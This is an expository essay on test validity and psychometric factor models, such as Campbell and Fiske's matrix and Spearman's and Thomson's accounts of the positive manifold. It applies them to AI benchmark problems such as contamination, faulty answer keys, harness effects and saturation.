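For example, suppose two tests with reliabilities of .80 and .70 correlate .56. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is .56 / √(.80 × .70) = .75. The agreement looks moderate but is fairly strong, because even two tests of exactly the same ability could be expected to correlate only about .75 at these reliabilities.

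Correcting for attenuation requires good estimates of reliability. If the estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can exceed 1. The correction also accounts only for chance errors. Scores on two tests may correlate because both tests are multiple-choice and some people are good at eliminating wrong options. That skill raises the correlation, and the correction raises it further.

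### Separating the ability from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait, such as reasoning, and a method, such as multiple choice. A researcher who uses only one method can't tell whether high correlations between tests come from the traits or the method. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

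The following invented results are for a battery that tests reasoning and knowledge, each with multiple-choice questions and with an open task in which people write their own answers. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, open task | Knowledge, open task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (.85) | | | |
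| Knowledge, multiple choice | .70 | (.85) | | |
| Reasoning, open task | .35 | .20 | (.80) | |
| Knowledge, open task | .20 | .35 | .70 | (.80) |

The two reasoning tests correlate .35, as do the two knowledge tests. Campbell and Fiske require at minimum that such correlations be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study, and these perhaps are. They also exceed .20, the correlation between tests that share neither trait nor method. But the two multiple-choice tests correlate .70, although one is meant to measure reasoning and the other knowledge, and so do the two open tasks. A person's multiple-choice knowledge score therefore predicts their multiple-choice reasoning score much better than their open reasoning score does. This battery mainly measures how well people handle each format.

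Unreliability does not explain the result, because correcting for it raises the .35 to only .42, while the two correlations of .70 become .82 and .88. A real link between reasoning and knowledge cannot account for all of the .70 either, because it should also appear across formats, where the correlation is .20. If the .35s and .70s were swapped, the same table would be good evidence that the battery distinguishes reasoning from knowledge.

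Campbell and Fiske also required that, when there are three or more traits, the correlations between them follow the same pattern whichever method is used. If reasoning correlates more strongly with mathematics than with spelling on multiple-choice tests, it should do so on open tasks too.

When Campbell and Fiske applied these criteria to published data, most of the tests did badly. In one example, people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. Scores on the same subject in different formats correlated .61 for mechanical facts and .51 for electrical facts, while scores on the two subjects correlated .63 within the verbal format and .64 within the pictorial one. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variation in these scores was common to all four tests, a little over 21% was specific to the format and a little over 11%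 to the subject. Campbell and Fiske warned against reading the 61% as general technical ability. It might come from experience in industrial workshops, from features that all the tests shared, such as multiple-choice questions, or from differences in motivation and practice at taking tests. They thought that deciding between these explanations would require more varied methods and traits.

Their classic case of failed discrimination is a test of "social intelligence" that Robert Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests (names and faces, humour, and other people's mental states) correlated only .23 to .31 with one another. Each correlated at least as strongly (.31 to .48) with the mental alertness subtest that used a similar kind of task. The scores were therefore no evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability.

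The best tests may have been better than these failures suggest. Campbell and Fiske did not search the literature exhaustively, and they acknowledged that their examples included few of the well-known successes of psychological measurement. Results were better for ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, made by the trainees themselves, their teammates and assessment staff. For 13 of 22 traits, correlations between different raters' ratings of the same trait clearly tended to exceed correlations between their ratings of different traits. Campbell and Fiske's method is still in use, and Marsh and colleagues have recently extended it using correlations between latent variables.

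### Relating scores to outcomes

Testers also compare scores with outcomes such as course grades or, for tests that employers use, job performance, because agreement among tests doesn't show whether the scores are related to anything people do outside them. The Woodcock-Johnson includes sets of cognitive tests designed to predict achievement in particular school subjects, and examiners compare the predictions with the pupil's scores on the achievement tests. Since both sets of scores come from the same battery, course grades would be a more independent check.

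Outcome studies can also understate how well a test predicts. A university has grades only for the students it admitted. If it admitted only applicants with high scores, their scores will vary little, and the correlation between scores and grades will usually be lower than it would have been among all applicants.

Comparing groups provides another kind of evidence. If people with dementia did as well on a memory test as others their age, that would be a strong reason to doubt the test. For the current Wechsler adult scale, Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the Numbers* (2025) lists special groups that include people with traumatic brain injury, mild cognitive impairment and mild dementia of the Alzheimer's type.

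### Norming the scores

Norming means testing the norm group. LaForte and colleagues report that the fourth edition's norm group contained 7,416 people from 46 American states and the District of Columbia, tested between December 2009 and January 2012. The fifth edition's norm group contained 5,837 people.

For the fourth edition, the developers set targets for characteristics such as region, sex and ethnicity, and selected people at random within that design. They then used weights to correct the remaining imbalances. Among schoolchildren, for example, 63.6% of the population but only 56.5% of the sample had a parent educated beyond high school, so each of these children received a weight of 1.122 for that characteristic. Children whose parents had stopped at high school were overrepresented and received a weight of 0.747. Each child's total weight is the product of their weights for all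 the characteristics. Weighting can correct proportions but can't make up for groups the sample barely includes, such as the 88 schoolchildren born abroad, who each had to count as more than two children.

Nobody in the norming study took all 51 tests. The test developers randomly assigned each person to a block of 15 to 19 tests, with some tests shared to link the blocks, and then estimated the missing scores. The gaps in AI models' benchmark results are rarely random. If AI developers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their models do well, the missing scores will be lower than the published ones suggest, a bias that random assignment prevents.

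Even a national norm sample can be a weak basis for comparisons with graduates. The fourth edition's sample included 775 people at college or university, of whom 172 were graduate students. If these graduate students were a simple random sample, the percentile rank of a person who scored at their median would have a standard error of √(.5 × .5 / 172), or 3.8 percentage points, so the true rank could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 57. Graduate students may also differ from employed graduates, some of whom were presumably among the sample's 2,086 adults outside education.

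### The steps that need many test-takers

An AI developer can define an ability, write a content plan and have experts check the items without testing any models. The statistical steps are harder to repeat with models, because item trials, reliability estimates, analyses of internal structure, comparisons with other tests and outcome studies all use differences among test-takers. Campbell and Fiske say that their method assumes an adequate sample of individuals.

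Correlations between tests can be estimated more precisely with more test-takers. If two tests correlate .50 in a random sample of 775 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .45 to .55. With 30 people it runs from .17 to .73, so the tests could have little in common or a great deal. Thirty AI models may provide even less information than 30 people, because models are often related. Ten versions of one company's model, for example, are likely to share training data and methods, so their results are not ten independent observations. Running one model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that model's performance but does not increase the number of test-takers.

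Norming AI models against one another also requires a defined population. The Woodcock-Johnson's developers could check their sample against the census. AI models have no census, and someone would have to decide whether old versions, lightly modified copies and unreleased models count. Norming a benchmark on human graduates avoids this problem because researchers can define and sample that population. But the resulting norms would not show that the benchmark measures the same ability in models as in graduates.

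### How much of this testers actually do

Few tests of people have been validated thoroughly. *Validation of educational assessments* compares validity to a scientific hypothesis, which evidence can support or refute but never prove. Validation therefore has no natural end, which makes it easy to stop early.

*A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education* counted how often researchers looked for each kind of validity evidence in studies of medical students' assessments. The two most common kinds were relations to other variables, in 136 studies (63%), and internal structure, in 103 (47%). Some studies, especially early ones, did not mention validity. These counts may make practice look worse than it is, since one study need not cover every kind of evidence if others cover the rest.

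Publishers of commercial batteries can pay for large norming studies, but the people who develop the batteries also produce much of the evidence for their validity. Kevin McGrew, for example, is an author of the Woodcock-Johnson, both technical abstracts, and the version of the theory behind the fifth edition's content plan. This overlap is a good reason to want independent studies as well, though it doesn't make the existing evidence wrong.

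Even taken together, all the studies of a test can leave gaps in the evidence. *Person-centered care assessment tool with a focus on quality healthcare* reviewed seven studies of a questionnaire about how far care is organised around the patient. All seven reported on content and internal consistency, and four on relations to other variables. None examined how people arrived at their answers or what followed from using the scores, and none tested whether the scores meant the same thing in different groups. Someone comparing staff in two countries with the questionnaire therefore could not tell from these studies whether equal scores reflected equally patient-centred care.

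## What AI benchmarks sample and how they are scored

The developers of the Woodcock-Johnson began with a theory of human abilities and wrote questions to cover it, whereas people who build AI benchmarks often begin with whatever questions they can get. This matters because calling a system "graduate level" first requires that the questions represent the domain and that the score is accurate.

### Whether a finite test can represent a general ability

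In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no benchmark can measure something as general as "language understanding", because any set of test data is finite and reflects the circumstances in which people collected it. They compared broad AI benchmarks to a fictional Sesame Street museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

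One of their examples is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. The creators gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and cut them to eight or nine, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing. Most of the selected tasks involved judging whether one sentence follows from another or means the same thing. The set did not systematically cover negation, or how context changes what a speaker means. A high GLUE score is therefore evidence of ability on the selected tasks, but only weak evidence of ability with the rest of language.

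Their other example is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs. In the 2011 version, 45% of images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India, so a system could score very well on it and still fail to recognise a wedding in Delhi.

Every test is finite, including those for people, but a test can support conclusions about a larger set of questions if it is a random sample of that set. If a chemistry department draws 300 questions at random from a bank of 10,000, a student's score on the 300 is a good estimate of her score on the whole bank. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can draw a random sample from it. The objection is therefore strongest against the broadest labels, and weaker against a label such as "undergraduate organic chemistry", which syllabuses define. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete,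 well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as systematic test suites and error analysis, for studying broader abilities.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" also argues that adding more tasks to a general benchmark would not fix it. That seems too strong when a theory identifies what is missing. The Woodcock-Johnson's developers made their spatial tests more demanding because theory had identified a gap, which presumably improved the battery.

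*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a statistical model that estimates capabilities from benchmark scores while allowing for model size and measurement error. Such a method can make better use of existing benchmarks, but it can't supply results on tasks the benchmarks don't include.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of current practice. It is more practical than an earlier paper by Raji, one of its co-authors, and ends with a checklist for improving benchmarks.

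The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

To check consistency, two reviewers independently coded each of 46 articles. Their average agreement was only moderate, at .524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random choices and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, .524 means that two reviewers gave the same answer for about 76% of articles. This limited agreement probably matters more for questions of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, than for simple facts, such as whether an article reports a statistical test.

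Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has several rival definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of all the articles with a widely accepted definition. For the rest, people may disagree about what even a perfect score means.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. More (36.9%) used tasks that resemble real ones, such as exam-style science questions, and 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks, such as reading invented conversations and answering questions about what each speaker believes.

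The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of benchmarks that relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using data because it is easy to get. The results section reports that 12.3% did so exclusively and "another 27.0%" in part, a total of 39.3%, but the recommendations section gives the total as 27.0%, so the true share is uncertain. Only 7.0% relied exclusively on random sampling from a defined set of tasks, the method that would justify generalising from a benchmark's items to the whole set.

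Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with reusing exam questions by citing AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows its questions tests little of a model's ability to handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want. About a third of the articles compared model results with a human baseline. The reviewers counted 31.2% as making a comparison with a more realistic setting, but most of these qualified because the reviewers judged the benchmark itself to be realistic. The detailed counts include only 23 cases in which authors compared their results with those from a setting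 closer to actual use. Only 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

A benchmark can have weaknesses on this checklist and still be useful. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to be a generally valid test of arithmetic, but they are less sure that its scores measure logical reasoning. They note that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K.

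The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those that appeared only in specialist journals or conferences. This is a large gap, because developers often quote such benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released, when they announce a model. The sample also ends in 2024, so practice may have improved since.

Uneven coverage is hard to spot from a benchmark's description. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds items on a given subject across more than 20 benchmark suites. The tool found far fewer relevant items for programming in Go, a widely used language, than for programming in Python. A high "programming" score may therefore mostly reflect performance on Python items.

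### Contamination

Even if the items represent the domain, construct-irrelevant variance can make a score wrong. Its best-known source is contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The original fixes are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

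OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for whether models had already seen the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone, and included the correct line numbers. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

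These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores. GPT-5.2's results on 31 problems give a rough idea of the effect. It solved all of them, although OpenAI considered them almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name that the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

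The 31 problems make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. In the six months before OpenAI published its analysis, the best score on the benchmark rose 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 problems by luck or skill, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the effect of contamination may have been as large as the progress that people were using the benchmark to track.

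Contamination of this kind raises the model's score but not the graduates' scores, so it biases the comparison in the model's favour. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this. For example, Epoch AI publishes only 12 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. However, OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not prevent every form of overfitting. Bean and colleagues point out that developers who repeatedly try to raise a score tend to adopt techniques that suit that particular benchmark. Scores then rise faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

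### Wrong answer keys

OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that its tests rejected correct fixes. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One problem involves changing how a program draws diagrams, and its tests check for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentions. A correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

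OpenAI chose problems that a model had found difficult, which likely include more of the faulty ones, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If correct repairs failed on all 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best model's score at the time.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it has similar problems. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found that the most common fault was lenient tests that barely checked whether the software did what the task required. Lenient tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so the number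 of faulty items alone is not enough to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

FrontierMath provides the best recent evidence of errors in mathematics benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that human checking found errors in 42% of the problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, but a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve, which helps to explain why the errors went undetected for so long.

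Models' scores rose after errors in FrontierMath were corrected, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcements. Rankings also held up better than scores on ImageNet. If a model tested on the old version of FrontierMath had been compared with mathematicians who took the corrected one, the errors would have made the model look worse than it was.

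### Wording and format

A test-taker can know the answer and still lose the mark because of how the question is worded or how the answer has to be written. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching to score at least some answers, and 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON. If the key reads "0.5" and the scoring program has no rule for fractions, a model that answers "1/2" gets no mark, although a human examiner would give a graduate the mark for the same answer.

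The format of test items can also change which model appears better. Diddee and colleagues compared models' knowledge of Hinduism on two kinds of item. Models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom when they had to pick out the right continuation of a passage, though the two sets of items may also have covered different parts of the subject. Measuring each trait by at least two methods, as Campbell and Fiske recommended, would expose such conflicts.

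Language models are more sensitive to small changes in wording than exam candidates usually are. Exams for people rarely repeat a question in different words, because most candidates who can answer one version can answer the others. For models, Bean and colleagues recommend including reworded versions of items and testing separately whether a model can follow the required format. This helps evaluators tell whether a wrong answer to a chemistry question comes from a lack of chemistry knowledge or a failure to follow the instructions.

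### The harness

The harness, the software around the model, has the largest of these effects in recent results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when a game becomes long. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting.

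| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. GPT-6 Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

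An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. It scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and the record was condensed.

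People soon mixed up the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, though much smaller than those reports implied.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize now reports both scores but considers the Standard harness the fairer comparison between developers, and thinks a truly general system should succeed in it. The disagreement is partly about which ability the test should measure. The lower score from the Standard harness is informative if deciding what to write down is part of that ability. But if the aim is to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar rules, erasing its reasoning after each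 move makes the test harder for an irrelevant reason. Human players remember their plans without writing them down, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions they faced in this respect.

Different harnesses can produce different scores on the same benchmark. OpenAI and Epoch AI once obtained different results on FrontierMath for the same models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing time, or a different subset of the problems, but readers can't tell which from a percentage alone.

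### Sampling error

Even with a perfect answer key and a fixed harness, a score varies with which questions happen to be in the test. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. If a system answers 90% of them correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the system's accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. Halving the interval would take four times as many questions, or 792. Running the same 198 questions five times would not halve it, because repetition averages out the model's inconsistency but adds no information about questions outside the test.

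When two systems are compared, the uncertainty in the gap between their scores depends on how many questions only one of them answered correctly. Suppose one system answers 178 of the 198 questions correctly and another answers 170, a lead of 4 percentage points. If the first got 9 questions right that the second missed, and the second got 1 right that the first missed, the lead is probably real, with an interval from about 1 to 7 points. If those numbers were 14 and 6, the interval would run from just below zero to about 8 points, and the systems might be equally good. The totals are the same in both cases, so evaluators need to publish results for each question.

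The ±4 points cover only random sampling error. They do not cover contamination, a wrong answer key, a pool that leaves out half the subject, or a change of harness, which moved GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A narrow interval can therefore make a score look more accurate than it is.

### Saturation

When scores approach the maximum, a test stops distinguishing between test-takers. Testers call this a ceiling effect, and AI researchers usually call it saturation. Epoch AI's formula for its capability index shows why. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.15, models with capabilities of 130 and 140 should score 50% and 82%. Models with capabilities of 150 and 160 are just as far apart, but they should score 95% and 99%. On a test of 198 questions, a gap that small can easily be due to chance.

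The ARC-AGI-3 results above show the same pattern. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort. In the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings, and slightly lower at maximum effort than at high effort. The Provider Adapter scores therefore don't show how much the extra reasoning helped.

Mathematics benchmarks are reaching the same point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and describes the benchmark as saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in that part, two of them public, so scores are based on the other 41, each worth 2.4 points. A score of 98% would mean one failure. With so few problems, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to almost 100%. Faulty items also matter more when scores are close to 100%, since one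 wrong answer in the key could account for the only failure.

Saturation is less of a problem for comparing a system with graduates than for comparing models. If graduates average 70% and a system scores 99%, the test clearly separates them on these items, although it cannot show how far apart they would be on harder ones. A score near 100% also doesn't mean the system has mastered everything the benchmark's name suggests. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general human-level ability, because the ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals, which situations outside the games often lack.

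Evaluators usually respond by writing harder tests. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. The problems are stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Models could not have memorised published solutions, because there were none, and scoring does not rely on an expert's answer key, which could contain errors. But almost every mathematics graduate would presumably score zero. A test hard enough to separate the strongest systems therefore measures almost none of the differences among graduates. A comparison with graduates needs questions that some of them can answer and others cannot.

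## When one score can stand for a broad ability

Treating a person's combined test score as a measure of "broad ability" needs its own justification, even if every question is representative and every answer key is correct. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about what would justify it. They largely agree on the statistical pattern in the scores but disagree about what produces it.

### The positive manifold

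In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's school marks with their ability to distinguish similar musical notes, shades and weights. At one preparatory school, every ability in his table correlated positively with every other. Classics and French correlated .83, English and mathematics .64, and musical talent and pitch discrimination .40, the lowest figure. Psychologists call this pattern, in which people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, the positive manifold. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, describe it as a robust finding across many kinds of cognitive task and many populations.

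The correlations could have been close to zero, but they could not all have been strongly negative. If good spellers tend to be bad at both arithmetic and drawing, then people who are good at arithmetic will tend to be good at drawing too. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, the educational researcher Godfrey Thomson (1951) noted that the average correlation among n tests cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −.11 for ten tests. He suspected that experimenters' expectations influenced which correlations they reported, but he also found it very hard to discover mental tests that correlate negatively.

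Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on one common function or group of functions. At a village school, the sensory tests had an average correlation of .38 with ratings of the children's intelligence. After he corrected for measurement error, the figure was about 1.00, so he concluded that what the sensory tests had in common was also what the ratings had in common. However, he estimated the error partly from disagreement among the tests of hearing, sight and touch, so he counted anything specific to one sense as error. His samples were also small. He had 33 children from a preparatory school, and his most important correlation there came from 22 of them.

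Spearman found that marks at Columbia University had lower correlations and followed his pattern only to a limited extent. He attributed this to specialisation, since students choose subjects that serve their main purpose and divide their effort accordingly. If he was right, a single score may summarise schoolchildren's abilities better than graduates' abilities.

### The one-factor model

The simplest model of the positive manifold treats each test score as the sum of two parts:

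xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's score on test i, g is the person's level on the general factor, and eᵢ is everything that affects only that test, including chance. Both xᵢ and g are measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading, λᵢ, is the correlation between the test and g.

Suppose a battery has four tests, with loadings on g of .8 for vocabulary, .7 for pattern puzzles, .6 for arithmetic and .5 for copying symbols at speed. People one standard deviation above the mean on g will average .8 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary but only .5 in copying symbols.

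The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. For vocabulary and puzzles, that is the average of (.8g + e₁)(.7g + e₂). The average of g² is 1, and every term containing e₁ or e₂ averages zero, because in this model the e parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other. This leaves .8 × .7 = .56. The other five correlations follow the same way.

| | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Arithmetic |
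|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | .56 | | |
| Arithmetic | .48 | .42 | |
| Copying symbols | .40 | .35 | .30 |

Spearman's followers checked whether one factor was enough by splitting four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations. If one factor is enough, the product is the same for every split. Here, .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .40 × .42 all equal .168. The check needs at least four tests. With only three, a researcher can nearly always find loadings that fit, because there are three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match.

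The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for. The squares here are .64, .49, .36 and .25, which average .435, so g accounts for 43.5% of the variance in the four tests. The other 56.5% is unrelated to g.

The total score reflects g better than most of the single tests do, because the contributions of g add up while the unrelated parts partly cancel out. Omega is the share of the total's variance that comes from what the tests have in common:

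omega = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σ(1 − λᵢ²)]

The loadings add up to 2.6, so g contributes 2.6², or 6.76, to the variance of the total score. The parts specific to each test contribute .36 + .51 + .64 + .75 = 2.26. Omega is therefore 6.76 / (6.76 + 2.26), or .75, and the total correlates with g at √.75, or .87.

Omega rises with the number of tests as well as with their loadings on g, so a battery of weak measures of g can still have a high omega. Twenty tests with loadings of .4 would have an omega of .79, although g would account for only 16% of the variance in each.

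### Broad abilities and omega hierarchical

Some tests have more in common than g. Spearman noticed this when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The factor shared by the Latin exercises correlated at .86, rather than 1, with the factor shared by the French exercises, so about 26% of the variance in each factor was specific to that language. Later researchers added "group factors" to the model for abilities that only some tests share.

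Suppose a battery has three verbal and three spatial tests. Each test has a loading of .5 on g and .6 on its own group factor, and the three factors are unrelated to one another. The variance of the total then has three sources:

- g contributes (6 × .5)² = 9.00.
- The two group factors contribute 2 × (3 × .6)² = 6.48.
- The parts specific to single tests contribute 6 × (1 − .25 − .36) = 2.34.

The sum is 17.82. Omega includes everything that tests share, including the group factors, so it is 15.48 / 17.82, or .87. Omega hierarchical includes only g, so it is 9.00 / 17.82, or .51. Chance and features specific to single tests have fairly little effect on the total, but only about half of its variance reflects a general factor. Omega hierarchical is therefore more relevant for judging whether the total can be treated as a measure of one broad ability.

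The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which guided the design of the Woodcock-Johnson, arranges abilities on three levels. The bottom level has many narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. Each belongs to a broad ability on the middle level, such as fluid reasoning or processing speed, and the general factor, g, is at the top. Tests of different broad abilities correlate only through g. For example, if a vocabulary test has a loading of .8 on comprehension-knowledge, which has a loading of .75 on g, the test's loading on g is .8 × .75 = .60. A second vocabulary test with the same loadings would correlate with the first at .8 × .8 = .64. A speed test with a loading of .8 on processing speed, which has a loading of .5 on g, would have a loading of .8 × .5 = .40 on g, so it would correlate with either vocabulary test at only .60 × .40 = .24.

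*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's general factor (g) at the top. It adds that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of people's lives beyond what g alone can predict. A person's profile across the broad abilities can therefore be informative even when the total score measures g well.

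This hierarchy describes correlations but does not identify their causes. Spearman sometimes made this distinction. *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008) quotes him telling a meeting in 1931 that the term G meant "a score-factor and nothing more". He then said that it behaved as if it measured an energy, and later a "power", of the mind.

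### The same correlations from many small elements

Thomson spent much of his career arguing that the correlations do not require any such power. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to simulate scores on ten imaginary tests. Each score was the sum of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 36 counted towards two to five tests each, and the other 109 counted towards one test each. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although there was none.

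Thomson acknowledged choosing this arrangement deliberately. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability did not exist, because he had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors.

His later version left the overlap to chance. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and people vary in which of them they have. Each test draws on a random selection, and a person's score is the number of those elements that the person has. Let vocabulary draw on a fraction .64 of the elements, puzzles on .49, arithmetic on .36 and copying symbols on .25. Vocabulary then uses 6,400 elements and puzzles use 4,900. The expected number that both use is .64 × .49 × 10,000 = 3,136, and the correlation is:

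3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = .56

In general, two tests that draw on fractions pᵢ and pⱼ have an expected correlation of √(pᵢpⱼ). The fractions are the squares of the earlier loadings, so √(pᵢpⱼ) equals λᵢλⱼ. The other five correlations are therefore .48, .40, .42, .35 and .30, exactly as in the one-factor model.

The two models describe the mind very differently. In the one-factor model, a single quantity accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores and contributes to every other test. In the sampling model, the four tests have only about 282 of the 10,000 elements in common, which is 4% of the elements that vocabulary uses. Most of the correlation between any two tests comes from elements that at least one of the other two tests does not use.

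Correlations alone cannot decide between these models. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, call them statistically indistinguishable but radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online notebook entry, tentatively suggests looking at people's expected scores instead. With one factor and four tests, these scores should lie along a line in a four-dimensional graph, but they need not form any such pattern if the mind has more elements than there are tests. Measurement error would blur the line, and the entry leaves open whether the idea would work.

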